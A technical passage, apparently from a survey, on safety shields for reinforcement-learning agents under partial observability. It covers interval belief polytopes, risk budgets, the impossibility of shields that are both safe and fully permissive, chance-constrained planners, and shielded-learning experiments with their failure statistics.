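A shield can track a set of beliefs that is sure to contain the true one, instead of a single belief with an error bound, and allow an action only if it passes at every belief in the set. Junges and colleagues track such sets exactly for their monitor, whose model leaves some behaviour unspecified. Each state has a fixed risk in their monitor, so the highest average risk always occurs at a corner of the set's convex hull, and the monitor can discard every other belief. But the number of corners can still grow exponentially with the length of the run.

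Scarbro and Mangal use an outer approximation that stays small. Their model has known transitions, but a neural network reads the sensor, and its error rates come from a finite set of labelled images. For each state s and network output o, they count how often the network gave o for images of s, and they turn the count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If an error never occurred in 100 images, its 95% interval still extends up to 0.036. A model with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 intervals, and for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be wider. The limit for that unseen error then rises to 0.088. (In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), the intervals are on the transitions instead, and the sensor is known.)

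The designer must also decide whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed during a run or may change at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls these static and dynamic uncertainty. Both give the same value for some models with visible states, but the paper notes that POMDP algorithms rest on different implicit assumptions about which kind applies. Scarbro and Mangal let the probabilities change at every step, which also covers the fixed case. The program can then update its set without storing the whole history, but the set is larger.

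Their set is a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. In the implementation, these are simply a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. After an action and an observation, the program updates the limits as follows:

1. It writes the belief after the transition, y, as a linear function of the old belief.
2. It multiplies each y(s) by w(s), the unknown probability of the observation in state s. A product of two unknowns isn't linear, so the program replaces it with four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. This is the McCormick relaxation.
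3. It divides by the total, as Bayes' rule requires. A change of variables, the Charnes–Cooper transformation, turns the resulting ratio into a linear objective without changing its best value.
4. It solves two linear programs per state, one for the smallest and one for the largest probability that the state can now have.

The new polytope contains every belief that the intervals allow, and usually some that they don't. A second linear program minimizes φ(b,a), the probability that the visible-state shield would allow the action, over this polytope. The action passes if the minimum is at least β. A shield that tests action risk could use the same polytope to find the largest average of an alpha-vector and compare it with λ, provided the vector's entries are upper bounds for every sensor within the intervals.

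Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that never change. State 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has two outputs, and the network has just produced the first. The intervals give this output a probability between 0.65 and 0.95 in state 1, but they also give the other output between 0.10 and 0.30. The two must add up to 1, which narrows the first range to 0.7–0.9. In the same way, the range for state 2 narrows to 0.2–0.4. The new probability of state 1 is

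b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂)

It is lowest when b₁ and w₁ are as small as possible and w₂ is as large as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give 0.54/0.62 = 27/31 ≈ 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield using the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and allow it.

If the network repeats its first output at the second step, the range becomes 0.671 to 0.968, and the action passes at β = 0.6. If the network gives the other output, the range widens to 0.127 to 0.771, almost twice its width after the first step.

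### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee of Scarbro and Mangal combines two probabilities. Let C be a set of safe states in which the run starts, and suppose that in C the visible-state shield allows only actions that keep the state in C with probability at least γ. If the true sensor probabilities lie within the intervals, the run stays in C for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H

The intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which is a probability over the random choice of training images. Scarbro and Mangal call this confidence λ, but elsewhere in this text λ denotes the risk threshold, which is unrelated.

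The proof multiplies one factor per step. Whenever the shield allows an action, the visible-state shield would allow it in the true state with probability at least β, and the process then stays in C at the next step with probability at least γ. To ensure this multiplication is valid, a designer can treat every departure from C as permanent and have the visible-state shield allow nothing outside C. Otherwise, an action might meet the threshold β partly because of runs that have already left C.

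For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the theorem guarantees a safety probability of only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Guaranteeing 0.95 over the same 20 steps would require β ≈ 0.9974. Safety in the experiments was higher than the guarantee. At β = 0.95, 66% to 73% of runs avoided failure in a 20-step taxiing task, and 92% to 94% did so in a 25-step navigation task, for which the guarantee is 0.28.

### Failures and stuck runs in four tasks

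The experiments cover four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet, in which an aircraft follows a runway's centre line by camera (16 states, 16 observations)
- Obstacle, a grid in which the agent has to avoid certain cells (50 states, 3 observations)
- CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole (82 states, 82 observations)
- Refuel, a grid with obstacles and limited fuel (344 states, 29 observations). Scarbro and Mangal changed this benchmark so that the agent can no longer observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

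The experiments compare the polytope shield with four others. The first uses only the latest observation. The second keeps a single belief, calculated from the estimated sensor probabilities. The third is a sampled version of the polytope method that keeps 500 beliefs and tries 100 random sensor settings at each update. The fourth is the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. The same trained controller proposes the actions in every run, and when a shield blocks a proposed action, it substitutes a random allowed one. A run ends in failure, gets stuck when the shield blocks every action, or finishes safely.

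The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs, out of 200 per condition, when the sensor probabilities are drawn at random from the intervals. For each shield with a threshold, it shows the results for the β that produced the fewest failures.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed / stuck | Obstacle: failed / stuck | Refuel: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow to run |
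| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | too many supports |

The bottom two shields have few failures on TaxiNet and Obstacle because they stop nearly every run. On TaxiNet, the support-based shield finds no winning support. The polytope shield fails less often than the single-belief shield on both tasks, including when an optimiser picks the sensor probabilities that cause the most failures. Its failure rates are then 27% on TaxiNet and 7.5% on Obstacle, compared with 37.5% and 12% for the single-belief shield.

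Part of this advantage comes from stopping more runs, since a stuck run can no longer fail. Among the Obstacle runs that didn't get stuck, 28% failed with the polytope shield and 34% with the single-belief shield, a much smaller difference than in the table. The TaxiNet result also depends on the threshold. The polytope shield failed in 25.5% of runs at β = 0.90 but in 34% at β = 0.95, hardly better than the single-belief shield's 35.5%. In a separate test with intervals of different widths, at β = 0.9 and with the harmful sensor probabilities, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the polytope shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The polytope shield got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

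### Sampling and simpler shields

The sampled version loses the guarantee because a sample contains only some of the possible beliefs and can miss the worst one, which may make the test too optimistic. The polytope contains all of them, though it may make the test too cautious. In the two-state example, the action fails the test at β = 0.6 because the probability of state 1 could be as low as 0.538. If a program drew b₁, w₁ and w₂ uniformly from their ranges, only about 2% of draws would give a value below 0.6. A sample of 100 draws would include none of these about one time in ten, and the shield would then allow the action. With more states, the worst case is harder to find by chance because more quantities must be near their limits at once.

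The polytope makes the shield less permissive. Scarbro and Mangal found that its worst-case values on TaxiNet were lower than those of sampled beliefs by an average of 0.0475 per tested action. This is an upper estimate of how loose the polytope is, because the sample may have missed some bad beliefs. But at β = 0.95, an action can exceed the threshold by at most 0.05, so a gap this large can block an action that is almost certainly safe. When the sampled beliefs had to use one fixed sensor setting for the whole run, the average gap rose to 0.0626. The increase is roughly how much the worst-case values fall when the sensor probabilities can change at every step.

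The simpler shields are better for finishing as many runs safely as possible. When β was chosen for that purpose and sensor probabilities were random, the single-belief shield finished 63% of TaxiNet runs safely, and the polytope shield finished 53%. On Obstacle, they finished 42% and 31%. On CartPole, where one observation almost identifies the state, every shield that could run finished at least 97% of runs safely without getting stuck, so tracking a set of beliefs would add little.

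The most surprising result came from Refuel at β = 0.5, where the shield that uses only the latest observation finished 97% of runs safely and failed in 3%. The single-belief shield finished 62% safely and failed in 0.5%. The controller was probably fairly safe already, so a shield that rarely intervened let it finish. A designer who can accept a 3% failure rate would choose the simpler shield here, but one who needs a rate below 1% would have to accept many stuck runs.

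The simpler methods are also faster. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the polytope. On Refuel, sampling took 384 milliseconds, and the linear programs were too slow to use. The polytope is therefore practical for small models in which observations leave several states plausible and the controller can wait a tenth of a second for each decision.

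## From safe-looking steps to a bound on the whole run

Every action a shield allows can have a risk within the threshold while the risk of the whole run exceeds it. With λ = 0.05, the rover's shield allows scanning at every lead, because the action risk of scanning is 0.0468 at a lead of 0 and falls towards 0.01 as the lead grows. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that scans forever, but the chance that a scan destroys the agent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 within 100 scans and approaches 1 as the number of scans grows.

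Each test assumes that the agent will follow the safest policy from the next step on. If the agent does something else, the next test makes the same assumption and does not count the risk already taken. Even a sensible agent can exceed the threshold this way. For example, a rover that leaves as soon as one side leads by two passes every test because the risk of exiting at that point is 0.0302, but its total risk from the start is 0.0559.

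Delta-shields have the same weakness, since they use only the current situation. If the number of steps is known, the designer can allow for the repetition in advance, as in the (βγ)^H theorem, but that guarantee weakens with every step. A tighter bound requires a shield that tracks what has happened so far in the run.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues studied what a shield with memory can achieve. Their shield receives the history and the agent's current choice, which may be a random choice between several actions. It either leaves the choice alone or replaces it with the safest actions. They define two properties:

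- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the total risk of the shielded run is at most λ.
- Strong permissiveness: if the agent's own policy already has a total risk of at most λ, the shield never changes any of its choices.

At λ = 0, a shield that allows exactly the zero-risk actions has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states for which no shield has both.

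The five states are a start, two middle states, a safe end and a bad end, and the risk threshold λ is 0.5. The only action at the start leads to each middle state with probability 1/2. In each middle state the agent can be careful, which leads to the safe end, or reckless, which leads to the bad end. A policy that is reckless in only one middle state has a total risk of 0.5, whichever state it is. Both such policies meet the threshold, so a permissive shield has to allow recklessness in each middle state. But it then also allows a policy that is reckless in both, whose total risk is 1. The shield cannot distinguish the three policies because each run visits only one middle state, so the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the other.

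The same model works for λ = 0.05 if the probabilities at the start are 0.025 for each middle state, 0.025 for going straight to the bad end, and the rest for the safe end. One reckless choice gives a total risk of 0.05, and two give 0.075.

An MDP is a POMDP in which every state has its own observation, so the theorem also rules out a general shield with both properties for POMDPs. The rover example shows the same conflict with a hidden state. Suppose λ is 0.051 and the rover leaves immediately if its first two scans both indicate the left side, but otherwise follows the safest policy. Its total risk is 0.0502. Leaving early only after two results for the right has the same risk. A rover that leaves early in both cases has a total risk of 0.0536, which is above λ. After two results for the left, a shield cannot distinguish this rover from the first one, because the two behave differently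 only after two results for the right.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can see the other branches, it has to assume something about them. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It starts with the slack, λ − r*(b₀), which is the difference between the threshold and the minimal risk at the start. It then adds up the extra risk of each choice along the history, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and allows the next choice if

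Σₖ Pr(history up to step k) · [r*(bₖ,aₖ) − r*(bₖ)] ≤ λ − r*(b₀)

This shield is strongly permissive because no policy with a total risk of at most λ exceeds the slack along any single history. Its safety guarantee is weak because it ensures only that each history it allows could have come from some safe policy.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only after the agent has been careful enough to keep the total risk within λ under that assumption. It is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, which means it changes a choice only if some unsafe policy could have produced the same history.

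Heck and colleagues define and test both shields only for visible states. Applying them to beliefs is an inference that rests on treating each belief as a visible state of a larger MDP. For the rover, the pessimistic shield allows only the safest action, because in any other branch the rover might scan until it is destroyed.

The optimistic shield has a slack of 0.0032 at λ = 0.05. Scanning uses none of this slack up to a lead of 2, because it is the safest action there. A history in which the first three scans agree has a probability of 0.30, and a fourth scan then uses 0.0025 of the slack. If the fourth also agrees, the shield blocks a fifth. But if the first three scans do not all agree, any history that later reaches a lead of 3 has a probability below 0.04. The weighted extra risks of scanning forever then add up to less than the slack, so the shield never intervenes. Under this shield,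 an agent that always tries to scan has a total risk of more than 0.40, which is more than eight times the threshold.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. Each is safe, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the five-state model with λ = 0.5, one such shield allows recklessness with probability up to p in the first middle state and up to 1 − p in the second. Every p between 0 and 1 gives a different saturated shield, and none is more permissive than another in every situation. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for finding one.

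These definitions use exact risks, which are rarely available for a POMDP. The optimistic shield adds the risk of the observed history to the risk of the safest behaviour in all other branches, and compares the total with λ. It stays strongly permissive if it uses lower bounds on the risk of those other branches and keeps its weak safety guarantee if it uses upper bounds, but it generally cannot keep both properties. The pessimistic shield needs upper bounds on the maximal risk, which a grid of beliefs supplies directly.

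### Building a safe shield from recorded choices

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and a log of histories, each paired with the choice the agent proposed there. For each entry, they compute how high the total risk could become if the shield also allowed that choice. They work backwards through the recorded histories, assuming the most dangerous allowed choice at each one and the minimal risk wherever the log ends. If the result is at most λ, they add the choice to the shield permanently; otherwise they discard it. The order of the log matters because allowing an early choice can use up risk that a more useful later one would have needed.

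For beliefs, an inductive upper bound can replace the minimal risk at the end of the log, as long as the shield follows the policy that gives this bound whenever it blocks a choice. The shield remains safe but rejects some entries that it would have admitted with exact values.

The construction can also run while the agent operates, but the shield may change only between runs. Suppose instead that the construction added each acceptable choice as soon as the agent proposed it. In the five-state model, each run would start from the same cautious shield and add the reckless choice in whichever middle state it reached. Every run would end badly, although every shield involved is safe.

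The experiments use a small corridor with a pit, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks, ranging from 15 to about 87,000 states. The table compares three shields with one that allows only the safest actions. Each pair of numbers gives the total risk and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and agent | Limit | Risk unshielded | Safest actions only | Additive delta-shield | Built from a log | Built from a log, without memory |
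|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0 / 2% |
| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.044 / 84% |
| Drone, greedy | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |
| Drone, random | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0 / 72% | 0.052 / 84% | 0 / 72% | 0.027 / 81% |

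The log-based shield uses almost the whole limit for the greedy agents, which optimise reward and ignore safety. It gains nothing for the random drone, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a recorded history. The version without memory uses only the current state, so it generalises better for the random drone, but it restricts the greedy drones much more. The additive delta-shield sometimes allows more while staying within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold.

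In most cases, permissiveness was close to its final level after 40,000 construction steps. The shields with memory answered at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes. Both figures would probably be worse for a POMDP, where observations multiply the number of histories. The zero-risk policies in these benchmarks also leave all of λ as slack, whereas the rover has only 0.0032 of slack out of its 0.05.

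### The risk budget rule

A shield can avoid the log if the agent chooses in advance how to distribute the permitted risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives every state a risk budget, which is the part of the run's permitted risk still available. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget for every state that could come next. The method assumes visible states, but its safety argument uses only one-step probabilities, so the rule can be restated for beliefs.

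Let B be the budget at belief b, and let Bₒ be the budget after observation o, which leads to belief bₒ. Let U be an inductive upper bound, one that some action at every belief keeps from rising on average. The agent may take action a if it can name budgets between 0 and 1 that satisfy two conditions:

p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · Bₒ ≤ B

Bₒ ≥ U(bₒ) for every possible o

The run starts with B = λ, which requires U(b₀) ≤ λ. In the first condition a violation counts as 1, so the immediate danger is subtracted from the budget, and the successor budgets can average at most what remains. Suitable successor budgets exist exactly when U(b,a) ≤ B, so the shield applies the familiar threshold test with the current budget in place of λ.

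The total risk of a run under this rule is at most λ. To prove it, consider any agent that obeys the rule, and show by induction on n that from a belief with budget B, the chance of a violation within n steps is at most B:

- For n = 0 the chance is zero, which cannot exceed B.
- Suppose the claim holds for n steps at every belief and budget. Over n + 1 steps, the chance of a violation is p(b,a) plus the chance of each surviving observation times the chance of a violation in the n steps after it. By assumption, the latter is at most Bₒ. The total is therefore at most p(b,a) + Σₒ Pr(o and survival | a,b) · Bₒ, which the first condition limits to B.

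The bound holds for every n, so it holds for a run of any length. It also holds for an agent that chooses between actions at random, if the first condition holds on average over its choice.

The proof doesn't use the second condition, which keeps the run from getting stuck. If B ≥ U(b), the inductive property provides an action with U(b,a) ≤ U(b) ≤ B, so at least one action always passes. A valid bound that isn't inductive can fail to provide such an action, as the constant 0.0468 did for the rover's first scan. Looser upper bounds don't change the limit on total risk, but they reserve more of the budget for each successor, so the agent has less of it to use.

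### Two scans from a budget of 0.05

The rover starts with a risk budget of 0.05, and its first scan has an immediate risk of 0.01. That leaves 0.04 for the surviving outcomes, which have a total probability of 0.99, so each can receive a budget of 0.04/0.99 = 0.0404. This is enough, because the minimal risk at a lead of 1 is 0.0371.

The second scan costs another 0.01. From a budget of 0.0404, the average of the two successor budgets can be at most 0.0304/0.99 = 0.0307. The second scan agrees with the first with probability 0.745 and disagrees with probability 0.255:

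0.745 · B(agree) + 0.255 · B(disagree) ≤ 0.0307

Giving both outcomes the same budget, 0.0307, would break the second condition. After a disagreement, the rover is back at a lead of 0, where even the safest policy has a risk of 0.0468. After an agreement, it needs a budget of only 0.0208. Disagreement must therefore receive the larger budget.

| | Minimum needed | Equal budgets | Minimum plus an equal surplus | Whole surplus to agreement |
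|---|---|---|---|---|
| After agreeing scans | 0.0208 | 0.0307 | 0.0241 | 0.0252 |
| After disagreeing scans | 0.0468 | 0.0307 (too low) | 0.0501 | 0.0468 |

In the third column, the budget after a disagreement is slightly above the run's initial budget of 0.05. This is sound because the more likely outcome receives a much smaller budget.

Leaving at a lead of 2 has a risk of 0.0302, which passes a per-step test at 0.05. The budget rule requires a budget at least as large as that risk, but the rover can have at most 0.0252 there, or 0.0297 if it favours results for one side from the first scan on. The shield therefore does not let the rover leave with certainty, but it does allow a random choice between leaving and scanning again. With a budget of 0.0252, the rover may leave with probability 0.47, because the average risk of that choice is within the budget.

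A rover can use its whole slack of 0.0032 for many extra scans on one unlikely history. The optimistic shield goes wrong because it allows every history the whole slack at once, whereas the budget rule makes the histories share it.

### How budgets fit with the impossibility theorem

If U equals the exact minimal risk, the budget rule can allow every safe policy, because the agent can set each budget to that policy's actual risk from that point on. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues because their shields receive only the agent's current choice, while under the budget rule the agent also announces its plans for branches that the run may never visit. In the five-state model, an agent that plans to act recklessly in the first middle state gives that state a budget of 1 and the second a budget of 0. If the run goes to the second state, the shield enforces the budget of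 0. An ordinary agent announces no plans, so a fixed rule in the shield divides the budget, and the theorem applies again.

The announcement makes learning harder, because the agent has to choose several numbers along with each action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents on a data-streaming task, several grid worlds and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. They set risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within these limits throughout training and earned almost the full reward in the grid worlds. In two tasks that involved crossing a bridge past lava, they learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which took the dangerous direct route.

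The rule needs correct transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each probability from samples and require the budgets to balance in the worst case within those ranges. They prove that the limit on total risk then holds with the same confidence as the ranges. In their experiments, a shield based on single best estimates often broke the limit when samples were few, while the robust shield kept to it but lost some reward. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a robust shield. The tests used three random seeds and 15 evaluation runs, which is enough to reveal a large violation of the limit but too few to confirm a limit of a few per cent.

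For beliefs, the worst case must also account for the sensor. With the scanner accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90 considered earlier, a budget of 0.05 is too small for even the first scan.

### Risk augmentation with a learned estimate

When no model is available, a learned estimate can replace U. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, call their version risk augmentation. A neural network, the critic, estimates the lowest expected cost after each action. The agent attaches a budget to each action it considers. If the average of these budgets exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost until the average no longer exceeds it. After the step, the new state's budget is its own estimated minimum cost plus any surplus the agent attached. This is the equal-surplus division in the rover's table.

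PROSH limits an expected discounted cost instead of the probability of a violation. The two are the same only if a violation has cost 1, can happen only once and is not discounted.

The guarantee also has an error term. If the critic's estimates are wrong by at most Δ and the discount factor is γ, the expected cost of a run that starts with a sufficient budget x is at most

x + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the second term is 0.2, four times the rover's whole budget. Reducing it to 0.005 would require a critic accurate to 0.000025 everywhere. The paper gives conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero with training, but the designer doesn't know its value at any given moment.

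In six simulated robot tasks, PROSH mostly kept the average cost below the limit, even early in training, while several standard methods exceeded it. On the two hardest tasks, which required navigating around hazards, it was among the safest methods but still had violations. The proof that its shield doesn't rule out the best policy covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't apply to a POMDP with random observations, where the next belief depends on chance.

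### Planners with a chance constraint

Planning researchers have approached the same problem differently. A chance-constrained planner searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose total risk is at most a given limit. Because the planner computes the whole policy, it can divide the risk among branches without needing an agent's plans. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the parts of the problem it hasn't explored.

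The planner RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) uses an estimate of future risk to search the tree of beliefs. RAMCP, from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, samples many simulated runs. Vulcan, which Ayton and Williams (2018) developed for problems with visible states, also samples runs but checks each history separately.

| Planner | What it limits | Unexplored branches | Guarantee if stopped early |
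|---|---|---|---|
| RAO* | probability of entering a bad state | risk assumed too low | none |
| RAMCP | probability that the total reward falls below a target | risk assumed to be 1 | holds, with a possibly higher limit |
| Vulcan | a measure of risk along every complete history | not counted | covers only the explored part |

RAO* is sound once its search is complete. If it stops early, it can count unexplored risk as zero. In the earlier example, this gives an estimated risk of 1/4, but the real risk is 3/4, which is above the limit of 2/3.

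RAMCP starts with an upper bound of 1 and lowers it only when a simulated run reaches the target reward. It stores each successful history in a tree with exact beliefs and recalculates the bounds of all the beliefs along that history. It then uses a linear program to choose a random mixture of actions that maximises reward within the limit. The program also gives a risk allowance for each possible observation, which becomes the limit at the next step, so RAMCP carries a risk budget too.

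If the bound after the first search is u and the limit is α, the chance of missing the target is at most the larger of the two. With α = 0.05 and u = 0.08, the planner can report that it guarantees only 0.08, and it then minimises risk instead of pursuing reward. A shield needs to behave this way when its calculation runs out of time. To use the planner for safety, the designer has to express a violation as a low total reward over a fixed number of steps. The basic version also requires the agent to observe its rewards, so it cannot handle a violation that the agent doesn't observe.

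The random mixtures improve performance substantially. In a maze with 67,584 states and a limit of 0.41, RAMCP earned an average reward of 1,167, compared with 645 for a version restricted to deterministic policies. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the averages were 696 and 107. The planner had five seconds for the first decision and a tenth of a second for each later one. Exact belief updates took most of the computation, and replacing them with particles would speed up the search but weaken the guarantee.

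Vulcan avoids dividing the risk at all. For a complete history without a violation, let rᵢ be the next-step risk of the i-th action and let S be the product of all the factors (1 − rᵢ). If every such history that the policy can produce satisfies

(1 − S)/S ≤ λ

then the total risk of the policy is at most λ. The reason is that the average of (1 − S)/S over all runs, counting failed runs as zero, equals the total risk. Each history can be checked without knowing the rest of the policy, which makes the search fast: Vulcan planned for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes. On smaller problems its policies earned a few per cent less reward than the best ones on average.

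The check can be far too strict for an agent that gathers evidence. For the rover's beliefs with λ = 0.05, it accepts three agreeing scans followed by an exit, where the measure is 0.036. The measure is 0.052 for two agreeing scans and an exit, and it exceeds 0.05 for five scans and an exit, whatever the scans show. After one contradictory result, the rover needs at least five scans to reach a lead of 3, so every policy that ends with the rover leaving the chamber fails the check. The budget rule averages over observations and finds such a policy with a total risk of 0.0468.

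## Shielding a learner and testing the result

The same short program applies a shield's bound at every step, during and after training, whichever bound the shield uses. Even with a correct bound, the shield can fail if this program has an error or responds poorly when no action passes the test.

### The loop at each step

1. Update the belief with the last executed action and the observation that followed. If the shield replaced the agent's choice, the update must use the replacement.
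2. Calculate lower and upper bounds on the action risk, either for the proposed action alone or for every action if the agent chooses from a list.
3. Allow each action whose upper bound is at most λ, or at most the current risk budget if the shield keeps one.
4. If no action passes, turn to the fallback.
5. Execute the chosen action and log the decision.

A useful log entry records the belief, the proposed and executed actions, both bounds, the threshold applied and the reason for the decision. If an action was blocked, the reason includes whether it was provably too risky or unresolved.

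During training, the shield must also filter the agent's random exploratory actions. The adaptive shield that Brorholt and colleagues published in August 2026 deliberately makes an exception. It starts without transition probabilities and estimates them as the agent learns. At first it blocks many actions only because it has little data on them, and it can't get that data unless the agent tries them. In 5% of steps, their agent therefore picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks. But about five actions in a 100-step run then bypass the shield and no risk bound holds during training, so this kind of exploration is best done in a simulator.

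### When no action passes

The shield can stop the run, follow a fallback policy or relax the test, and each choice changes the guarantee.

If the model included a stop action that was certain to be safe, the shield could always allow it because its risk would be zero. So when the shield allows no actions, usually either the model has no stop action or stopping is dangerous too. A rover that stops and waits for rescue relies on help that the model doesn't describe, so the calculated risk doesn't cover what happens next.

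A fallback policy's proven upper bound on risk holds as long as the policy stays in control. At λ = 0.04, for example, the safest policy takes over from the rover at a lead of 0, with a risk of 0.0468. If the shield returns control as soon as an action passes again, the agent may leave at a lead of 2, which raises the risk to 0.0559. A designer who wants control to return to the agent needs a risk budget to limit the total risk.

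The third choice is the relaxed rule of Brorholt and colleagues, which allows every action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by at most a small amount κ. The threshold λ doesn't limit the risk at steps where this rule applies. If the shield knows the exact risks, each step adds at most κ to the lowest achievable risk, so n steps can add up to nκ. With κ = 0.01, as in their experiments, 20 steps can add up to 0.2.

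In their aircraft task, the agent has to avoid another aircraft over 20 steps, and the shield has a threshold of 0.05. The shield mostly used its fallback, the relaxed rule, and the final policies had an average collision risk of 8.3%. Part of the excess may come from errors in the estimated model or from risk that accumulates over allowed steps. But when a shield uses its fallback most of the time, there is little reason to expect its threshold to hold. The agent in this work sees the state, and hidden states would make empty sets of allowed actions more likely.

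### Learning behind a support-based shield

Carr and colleagues ran the main early experiments on shielded deep reinforcement learning under partial observability. They used five learning algorithms and six small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid with hidden traps or evading a faster robot. They warn that a shield may leave the agent with no action if it only forbids bad states, so theirs also keeps the goal reachable.

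The table gives their results for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, over 5,000 episodes. An episode can have at most one violation, and the numbers are averages over the six tasks.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

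The two zeros are consistent with the shield's guarantee that the agent is certain to avoid danger. The third row shows that an agent trained behind a shield may not learn to avoid danger itself, because it never experiences the consequences. Phasing the shield out lets it learn this but allows a few violations. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input sped up learning but did not prevent violations.

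The shield also helped the agents learn, because longer episodes gave them more chances to find the goal. In the trap grid, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but with it the agent survived and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The benefit was small in the evasion task, where a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it.

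*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* extends the method to larger models by splitting the state space into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. It computes a sub-shield for each part and allows only actions that every relevant sub-shield allows. On a pursuit task with 49,235 states, computing the sub-shields took 4,601 seconds, while computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds. The largest model solved with a single shield had 10,368 states. The listed sizes show about a fivefold gain, although the abstract reports two orders of magnitude.

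Agents with sub-shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning and 95% afterwards. The corresponding rates were 90% and 95% with a single shield, and 25% and 40% with no shield. The paper's violation counts for unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those of Carr and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence of the danger of running without a shield.

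The theorem again guarantees certain avoidance, but it doesn't rule out an empty set of allowed actions. For example, if the agent may be in either of two rooms, and one sub-shield allows only a move left while the other allows only a move right, no action satisfies both. A designer who combines sub-shields therefore needs a fallback for such cases.

### Pruning before or during a planner's search

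A shield can also restrict a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, add a support-based shield to POMCP, a planner that represents the belief by particles and builds a search tree from thousands of simulated runs. They compare two places for the shield:

- Pruning before the search removes forbidden actions at the current belief only.
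- Pruning during the search also removes forbidden actions at every later belief that the simulations reach.

Pruning before the search keeps the next action safe, but the simulations may still rely on a dangerous shortcut that the shield will block when the agent gets there. The planner then overestimates the value of heading towards that shortcut. In a refuelling task on a 9-by-9 grid, the average return was −262 with pruning before the search and 905 with pruning during the search. Pruning during the search had the higher return in all 15 comparisons.

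Without a shield, POMCP entered unsafe states between 0.5 and 192 times per run on average, depending on the model. None of the shielded planners entered one. Planning took at most about 1.5 seconds per step, with or without a shield. With sub-shields, the method handled a model with 1.2 million states.

Each average covers only ten runs. Even if none had a violation, the risk could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends on the theory, which guarantees that unsafe states are avoided only if the particles include every possible state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a particle belief can miss an unsafe state. They start with 10,000 particles, but beliefs deep in the search tree may have only a few.

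This would be a greater problem for a bounded-risk shield, because with a single particle it would treat the state as known and could greatly underestimate the risk. A sensible compromise is to prune during the search only where a belief has enough particles, and to always run the full test on the planner's final action. The early pruning then affects only the quality of the plan, because the final test provides the guarantee.

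### Learned failure estimates with a moving threshold

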